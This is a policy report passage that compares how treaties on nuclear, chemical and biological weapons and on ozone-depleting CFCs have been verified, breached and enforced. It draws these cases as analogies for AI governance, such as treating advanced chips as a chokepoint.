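The officials who argued in 1963 over whether to allow three inspections or seven had little experience of inspection to go on, but three later treaties provide some. Almost every government has renounced chemical and biological weapons, and most have renounced nuclear ones. All three kinds of weapon inspire horror, but governments check the bans in very different ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects weapons depots and private factories, but nobody regularly inspects for biological weapons.

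The nuclear ban is also narrower than the chemical and biological bans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises not to acquire any.

### Why inspectors can count bomb material

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Most power stations use fuel at 3–5%, and weapons use about 90%. To raise the share, a plant spins uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which removes a little more of the heavier uranium-238. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel to extract it. Both routes take specialised equipment and usually years of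 work, whereas the principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on nuclear risk, identifies the material as the chokepoint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews works on AI governance, several of which propose treating advanced chips the same way.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 825 of the other 993 to reach 4% uranium-235, about 988 to reach 60% and about 992 to reach 90%. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 60% is therefore much closer to a bomb than one might infer from the percentage.

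American officials saw in the 1960s that spying alone would not be enough. One argued in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant but could not usually tell what went on inside, as Vaynman and Volpe found in the archives. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and plants, and IAEA inspectors check the books. For each plant and period they calculate:

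material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles can show how highly a plant has enriched uranium. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use material within about a month.

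When inspectors compare the nuclear material that enters a plant with what leaves or remains, the amounts rarely match exactly, because measurements are imperfect. If a hypothetical reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure the flow only to within 1%, they could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. At large plants, inspectors therefore depend heavily on cameras and seals.

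Accounting covers only what a government declares, but export controls make it harder to build an undeclared plant. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of equipment they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and soon formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. A determined government can still get the equipment, but it has to pay more, wait longer and place orders that an intelligence service may notice.

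### Nine armed states and six safeguards breaches

Forecasters expected the bomb to spread much further than it did. According to Asterisk, in early 1963 McNamara named eight countries that might have it by 1973. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built it later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. After the Indian test, the CIA listed ten more candidates, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the bomb since.

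Nine states have nuclear weapons today. By looser counts, about 30 governments have at least explored building them, and most never built one. South Africa made six weapons and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in exchange for money and security promises.

The IAEA's governing board has found six NPT members in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. One of them, North Korea, later built nuclear weapons.

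In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site where inspectors were visiting other buildings. The inspectors found Iraq's declared material in order. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and United Nations teams then dismantled it. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. It is voluntary, and about 140 states have accepted it.

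In 1992 inspectors compared samples of North Korea's plutonium and waste with the country's declaration and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first warning. Other governments tried aid, sanctions and negotiation. The United States considered an air strike in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Early detection was of limited use because governments had no effective response that they were willing to carry out.

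### The Khan network

Libya's programme depended on a private business. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them to make bomb material. From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of European, Asian and African businessmen sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

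A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network got round export controls by splitting up the work. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, traders in Dubai relabelled and forwarded shipments, and workshops elsewhere supplied pumps, motors and valves. Many of these items have ordinary industrial uses, and several of the countries had weak export laws. Libya reportedly paid the network tens of millions of dollars, and it also received a bomb design. American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television two months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

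Robichaud writes that export controls held up surprisingly well even against Khan's network. That is fair for Libya, which had only a few centrifuges running after years of work and a great deal of spending. Its engineers could buy parts, but not the skill to make thousands of machines work together, and nobody was selling bomb material in quantity. It is too generous for Iran, whose first large enrichment plant used a copy of Khan's centrifuge. Sellers seeking profit therefore got equipment past the controls, but bomb material remained scarce. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to pass export laws and to make it a crime to help private groups obtain such weapons.

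### Iran's missing uranium and the end of New START

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 even though Iran was complying, as Perkovich's *No Losers* acknowledges. Iran then enriched uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it had 440 kg enriched to up to that level, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. That uranium contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, though Iran would still have had to enrich it further and build the weapons.

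On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 2026) reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants, but according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) noted that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026.

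Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the three months before the agency's November meeting they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Britain, France, Germany and the United States insisted in a September 2026 statement that no technical or safety reason prevented the inspectors from going back (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran would have a motive to conceal its uranium if it wanted a bomb, but also if it only feared that declaring the uranium's location would invite another attack. Either way, inspectors will find it hard to close the gap in the accounts, because the material balance needs a verified opening stock.

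The limits on existing arsenals have fared worse. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to conduct up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

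Moscow offered to keep New START's main limits after the treaty expired, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and so has less reason to accept a cap. On 19 November the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

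Decades of such agreements accompanied a fall from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, according to Perkovich. When New START lapsed in 2026, the two governments no longer agreed on which countries a limit should cover. They could still photograph each other's missile silos, so a failure to detect cheating does not explain the lapse.

### How inspectors check a commercial industry

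The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans making, holding or using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The ban covers substances nobody has invented yet, but inspectors need something more specific to look for, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules.

| Schedule | Peaceful use | Example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold at most one tonne, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
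| 2 | Limited | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Companies declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times that |
| 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, used in plastics | Companies declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |

Governments also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of them to weapons production. In a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections across around 5,000 eligible sites. Inspectors therefore visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they go more often to the plants that pose the greatest risk.

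A chemical company has more to hide from its competitors than a nuclear power station, because its recipes, catalysts and customer lists may be worth more than the plant. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons technology had few military uses but was widespread in the civilian economy, so most objections to inspection came from business. Firms helped design the rules, and American and European companies hosted trial inspections during the talks.

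The chemical weapons inspection system limits what inspectors learn at each step. Inspectors normally give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for at most 96 hours. At a Schedule 3 plant they can stay for at most 24 hours. They compare production records with the declaration, tour the declared plant and may take samples to check that it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW can set its portable analysers to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so an inspector learns whether sarin is present but not what else the company is making. Staff must keep what they see secret, and a commission hears disputes over leaks. An OPCW official told members that this secrecy is essential because the inspections are so intrusive (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

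Commercial interest made companies wary of inspectors but also gave them a reason to accept the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so American producers would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out. Their main trade association campaigned for ratification in 1997.

Some of the protections for inspected countries weakened the inspections. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids sending samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If every country claimed the same right of refusal, a government hiding a violation could use it to block an inspection.

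The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but must try to answer the suspicion in some other way. In the treaty's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have had to reveal some of its intelligence and risk finding nothing, and it could have expected a demand for an inspection in return.

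### Declared stocks destroyed, hidden ones used

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched them destroy all of it. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. No other agreement has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of an entire class of weapons under inspection.

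The failures involved weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks between 2014 and 2018. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The full extent of its chemical weapons programme began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs found in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

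The Soviet Union secretly developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks, and Russia did not declare them. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died from the agent left in a discarded perfume bottle. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies involvement in both attacks, but Britain charged Russian intelligence officers with the first, and Perkovich treats such killings as clear Russian breaches. The general ban had always covered these agents, but members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019. Routine factory inspections would not find the few grams an assassin needs.

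The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (October 2025) refers to a growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use. Many came from the war in Ukraine, where each side has accused the other.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the other four permanent members have a veto. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore saw little risk in a ban it could not check.

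The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From about 1973, an organisation called Biopreparat used civilian research as cover for work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. It and related military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Biopreparat's scientists tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics using the new techniques of recombinant DNA, whose use Western biologists had briefly paused.

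In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some prominent Western scientists accepted the Soviet account. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories and the visits gradually ended.

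From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a protocol with declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the roughly 200-page draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The American drug industry had similar worries. Other governments, including close allies, thought that a weak check was better than none.

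The American objection had substance. A laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial, so inspectors cannot track quantities as they do with plutonium. Staff can also sterilise a fermenter in hours and go back to making vaccine. But two episodes suggest that inspectors can detect a large programme. British and American experts who toured four Biopreparat sites in 1991 left convinced that the work was for weapons, although they had a defector's account to guide them. In Iraq, UN inspectors noticed that the government had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and that it could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The 2001 protocol would have given inspectors much weaker powers than they had in Iraq. It might have missed a small programme, but it might still have made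 one the size of Biopreparat hard to sustain.

The taboo on biological weapons had some effect even without inspectors. No state is known to have used them openly on a battlefield since Japan did so in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and no government now admits to wanting them. The Soviet programme's leaders kept up a cover story because they thought the truth would be damaging, which is itself evidence of the norm. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful militarily, because they could not deter enemies who did not know about them. But the norm did not stop tens of thousands of trained people from taking part in the programme. Many Soviet scientists believed that the United States was secretly doing the same, and the state controlled their careers and punished disclosure. It also isolated them from colleagues who would have objected, and such isolation weakens a professional norm.

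### Did inspection make the difference?

The record seems to favour inspection, since the largest known violation was of the only one of the three treaties without inspectors. But three treaties are a small sample, and the weapons differ in other ways.

Military usefulness could explain much of the chemical record. Gas works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits, and the great powers had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, so they gave up little when they destroyed their stocks. Iraq's attacks on Iran in the 1980s and Syria's on its own cities show that governments still found gas useful against people without protection. Usefulness explains the biological record less well. Most generals thought germs slow and unpredictable, yet the Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal.

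Alliances are a strong rival explanation for nuclear restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw support when South Korea and Taiwan pursued their own bombs. Sweden, which had no formal alliance, dropped its programme in the 1960s. Canada and Australia also decided against the bomb before the modern system of safeguards existed. Inspection cannot explain those choices, but it may help to explain why they lasted, by assuring each country that its neighbours were keeping the same promise. The best example is Argentina and Brazil, which ended their rival programmes around 1990 and set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Both had already returned to civilian rule and wanted better relations, so inspection confirmed a change of policy that had other causes.

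The effects of cost and physics are harder to separate from those of inspection. An enrichment plant is expensive, so fewer governments attempt one. It is also large, depends on unusual equipment and handles material that inspectors can weigh. These features would limit the spread of nuclear weapons even without inspection, and they also make inspection work. Producing biological weapons involves none of them. Because governments inspected most closely where the technology was already easiest to control, a simple comparison of the three treaties exaggerates what the inspectors achieved.

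Taboos on use are another explanation for restraint. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, since neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In her account, American leaders had come to regard the weapons as unacceptable, or at least knew that others did. Asterisk links this taboo to the norm against acquiring the bomb, because a weapon that a government can hardly use is less worth having. Surveys cast some doubt on the taboo's strength. In 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran, and nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

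Richard Price traces the chemical taboo to a ban on gas shells that European powers agreed in 1899, before anyone had used such weapons in a modern war. The ban failed in the First World War, but it had already set gas apart as a weapon whose use had to be justified. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then prohibited use but let countries build stocks. Italy broke it in Ethiopia, and Japan in China. In the Second World War the main European armies held large stocks and did not use them against one another on the battlefield, although fear of retaliation was probably as important as the taboo. For more than 70 years the taboo and deterrence limited when states used gas, but did not lead the largest powers to destroy their stocks.

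Comparing one government's conduct under different rules is the most informative approach, because it holds more of the other causes constant. Moscow ran a secret biological programme with tens of thousands of staff when there was no inspection, but under inspection it destroyed 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and appears to have kept only a small hidden capability. Some of this difference comes from the end of the Cold War, since Russia in 1997 was poorer and less hostile than the Soviet Union of the 1970s, and the United States and others helped pay for the destruction. Iraq shows a similar contrast under a single ruler. Saddam Hussein cheated on a large scale when inspectors saw only what he declared, and had abandoned his programmes by the mid-1990s under far more intrusive inspection, although sanctions and the threat of bombing also pressed him to give them up.

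These cases suggest that inspection mainly reduces the scale of cheating. A government can hide bombs in a warehouse or a few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory, but it has much more trouble hiding large-scale production. Limiting scale matters most for nuclear weapons, because making fissile material requires an industry, and less for biological weapons or assassination with nerve agent, where a small quantity is enough.

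### Durability of the three bans

All three weapons were feasible before governments agreed to ban them, so the periods below start when each treaty came into force.

| Measure | Nuclear (NPT, 1970) | Chemical (1997) | Biological (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first known breach | About 10 years (Iraq) | About 7 years (Libya's incomplete declaration in 2004), or none if Russia hid Novichoks from the start | None (Soviet Union) |
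| Known breaches | Six states in breach of safeguards | At least three states: Libya, Syria and Russia | At least three states: the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq |
| Did they spread? | Khan supplied three countries, but no wider rush followed | Repeated use by Syria, and new allegations elsewhere | No known copying |
| Did the rule recover? | Largely after Iraq and Libya; not in North Korea; unresolved in Iran | Partly: Syria lost its vote and Novichoks joined the list, but allegations continue | Partly: Russia admitted the Soviet programme, but nobody has verified its end |

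The record is least complete for biological weapons. The Soviet programme became known largely through defectors, and the details of South Africa's emerged after apartheid ended. A government that has had no defectors and no change of regime could still be hiding a biological weapons programme.

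## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a checked limit on a profitable product

Governments were the main customers for the weapons they banned, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that private companies sold at a profit and households used every day. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, formed the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. They were cheap, stable, nonflammable and barely toxic.

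In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

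### A large market with few producers

Companies made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1980s. In the United States, an industry group valued the goods and services that depended on them at about $28 billion a year. Selling the chemicals themselves brought in much less. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply, and its CFC sales were roughly $600 million a year, or 2% of its total sales.

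Thousands of firms used CFCs, but only five made them in the United States, and at most a few dozen made nearly all the world's supply. A government could therefore limit CFC use by every refrigerator factory and foam maker in the country by limiting production at a handful of chemical plants.

The cost of a limit was also low compared with the harm it would prevent. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Few governments considering a limit on a technology have had such a favourable estimate.

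### How the limit works

The Protocol caps both what each country produces and what it consumes. It defines consumption by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. If a country made 100 weighted tonnes, imported 20 and exported 50, its consumption would be 70. Governments can calculate this from national totals, so no one has to track individual refrigerators or spray cans. One country's exports should appear as another's imports, so the two sets of figures can be compared.

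The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their CFC use by 1998. Members tightened the schedule as the science and the substitutes improved, and gave developing countries more time.

| Step for the main CFCs | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the 1995–97 average |
| Cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
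| Ban, with small exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

Each government reports its figures every year to the Ozone Secretariat, a United Nations office in Nairobi. No international inspectors visit the factories. A committee of ten member countries reviews cases of non-compliance, usually starting by asking the country for a plan to fix the problem. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop production on time, the other members restricted its exports of CFCs. Donors later paid to close its plants, which shut in 2000.

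Members may not trade with countries outside the treaty in the controlled chemicals or in products that contain them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out to profit from CFCs would have lost most of its export market. South Korea, which was expanding its CFC production and exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

Since 1990 the Multilateral Fund has also paid poorer countries' extra costs of changing to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries jointly decide how to spend the money. In 1999 China agreed to close its CFC plants in stages for $150 million. China and India both joined the treaty only after the other members had agreed to create the fund, but the trade restrictions were tightening at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the restrictions mattered more.

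The remaining check is atmospheric monitoring. CFCs have no significant natural source and mix through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can detect a leak in Asia. Producers cannot refuse this inspection, and it reveals no trade secrets beyond the emission itself, which largely removes the transparency–security trade-off. Few other forbidden activities produce such a signal, and AI training may not. Distinguishability is still a problem because gas from an illegal factory is identical to gas leaking legally from old foam.

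### Substitutes and the producers' change of position

The producers resisted regulation for more than a decade. DuPont promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful, and then disputed the evidence. It cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when further regulation looked unlikely. The likely substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

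In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Early in March 1988 its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. Later that month an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

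DuPont, the largest company in the industry, probably had reasons besides the science for supporting a worldwide limit. It faced possible lawsuits and stricter American rules, and it was better placed than most rivals to sell the replacements, which commanded higher prices. A worldwide limit would serve its commercial interest by protecting it from competitors who kept selling the cheaper product.

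The first substitutes also caused problems. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The first large evasion came from the gap between the two phase-out schedules. American motorists still needed CFC-12 to refill old air conditioners after the 1996 ban, and a federal tax had already made it expensive. Russia and several developing countries were still making it cheaply. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which traders could legally import with a permit, or declared shipments as goods in transit and then sold them locally. Estimates of illegal imports to the United States reached 10,000 tonnes a year or more. Officials in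 Miami ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs by value among smuggled goods.

American prosecutors convicted dozens of smugglers, and in 1997 members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports. Russia's plants closed, which removed one source, and demand shrank as drivers scrapped their old cars. Smuggling later moved to developing countries as their own deadlines approached. Policing alone probably would not have ended the trade while cheap supply and a large stock of old equipment remained.

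### The CFC-11 breach

CFC-11 was used mainly as a propellant and a foam-blowing agent. By 2010 governments reported almost no production, so emissions should have dwindled as old foam and equipment released what was left. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen instead. They averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

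The team first noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Natural variation in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it could have explained the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with high levels of CFC-11 had also begun to show high levels of other industrial gases, and wind records linked those samples to eastern Asia.

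Montzka and colleagues then tested the other explanations. In computer simulations, changes in the winds could account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Old foam could explain the rest only if its leakage rate had doubled in 15 years, but emissions in the United States, where many CFC-era buildings stood, were falling. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

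A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the gas to eastern China. Their study, published in *Nature* in May 2019, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to record individual plumes of pollution. By combining these spikes with models of the wind, the team estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and nobody has located the rest. The Conversation (2019) noted that few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to do so.

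In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese makers of insulating foam, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Some makers told investigators and reporters that they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials inspected foam factories and closed some illegal plants, but they reported finding far too little CFC-11 to explain the emissions.

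Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimated the region's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the breach. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000. The timing suggests that exposing the breach and the Chinese crackdown stopped most of the production, though China was also tightening enforcement against polluters in general.

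Detection was slow. Emissions began to rise in about 2013, but the public did not learn of the breach until the first paper appeared in May 2018, roughly five years later. Scientists had not located the source of much of the increase until the second paper appeared in May 2019. The atmosphere held roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and an extra 13,000 tonnes a year changed that by only about a quarter of 1%, so scientists needed several years of data to rule out a change in the winds.

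Air measurements also show how much gas escapes rather than how much factories make, and foam traps much of the gas for decades. By 2020, the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock in foam and equipment, which will leak out slowly. EIA (2021) complained that the exact scale of the breach was still unknown three years after its discovery.

Ozone depletion builds up over decades, so members could respond five years late and still prevent most of the harm. EFCTC, a European industry body, calculated that the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. Later scientific reviews also expected little effect, provided the emissions stayed down. A five-year delay would be disastrous for a limit on nuclear weapons, because a state could build a bomb in that time.

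### Did inspection matter, or only substitutes?

Companies may have given up CFCs because they had something else to sell, with checking contributing little. The differences between chemicals under the same treaty support this. Methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to sterilise soil, was harder to replace, and in 2005, when the ban took effect in developed countries, the United States still had exemptions for more than a third of its former use. Airlines still carry the fire-suppressing gas halon 1301 because no effective alternative exists, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). All these chemicals had similar reporting and trade rules, so the quality of the substitute probably explains much of the difference.

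But substitutes did not spread by themselves. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, yet world production had recovered by the mid-1980s as other uses grew, and DuPont had little reason to finish developing replacements until it expected a limit on CFCs. The CFC-11 breach is stronger evidence that substitutes alone were not enough. Substitutes for foam had been on sale for years, but some manufacturers returned to the banned chemical because it saved them money. Only independent measurements exposed the breach, which national reports had not shown, and production fell within about a year of the exposure.

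On this evidence, a nearly complete phase-out required both adequate substitutes and a binding limit. The small number of producers made the early cuts fast and easy to administer, but helped less later, when small hidden plants could supply the illegal market. Trade restrictions or payments, and probably both, were needed to bring in countries that could otherwise have taken over the business. Atmospheric measurement mattered little while large, well-known companies were closing their plants, but became essential once the remaining offenders were firms that nobody was tracking.

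Detection also has to lead to action. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Since about 2014, measured emissions have been far higher than countries' reports imply. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites studies that attribute 20–50% of the gap to eastern and northern China. Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

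They did agree on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated a need of about $1.3–1.8 billion, according to a note the Ozone Secretariat (2026) prepared for the meeting. Existing monitoring is also under strain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

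### Durability and the state of the ozone layer

CFCs were in use long before the limit, so this report counts the time to the first breach from 1989, when the Protocol came into force. The first large breaches, smuggling and Russia's late production, came within about seven years. The CFC-11 breach began about three years after the worldwide ban of 2010. There have been many small breaches, but only one known case of secret CFC production large enough to change global emissions. Smuggling spread between countries and then declined with demand. The CFC-11 production may have spread beyond eastern China, since part of the rise in emissions remains unexplained. Compliance recovered after both the early breaches and the CFC-11 breach. The average rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2016 was less than 4% of their late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year.

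Every country has now ratified the Protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but NOAA (2026) attributed its size to the weather and considered long-term recovery on track.

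A gap in the original rules may slow that recovery. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that the process consumes them completely, but more escapes than expected. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

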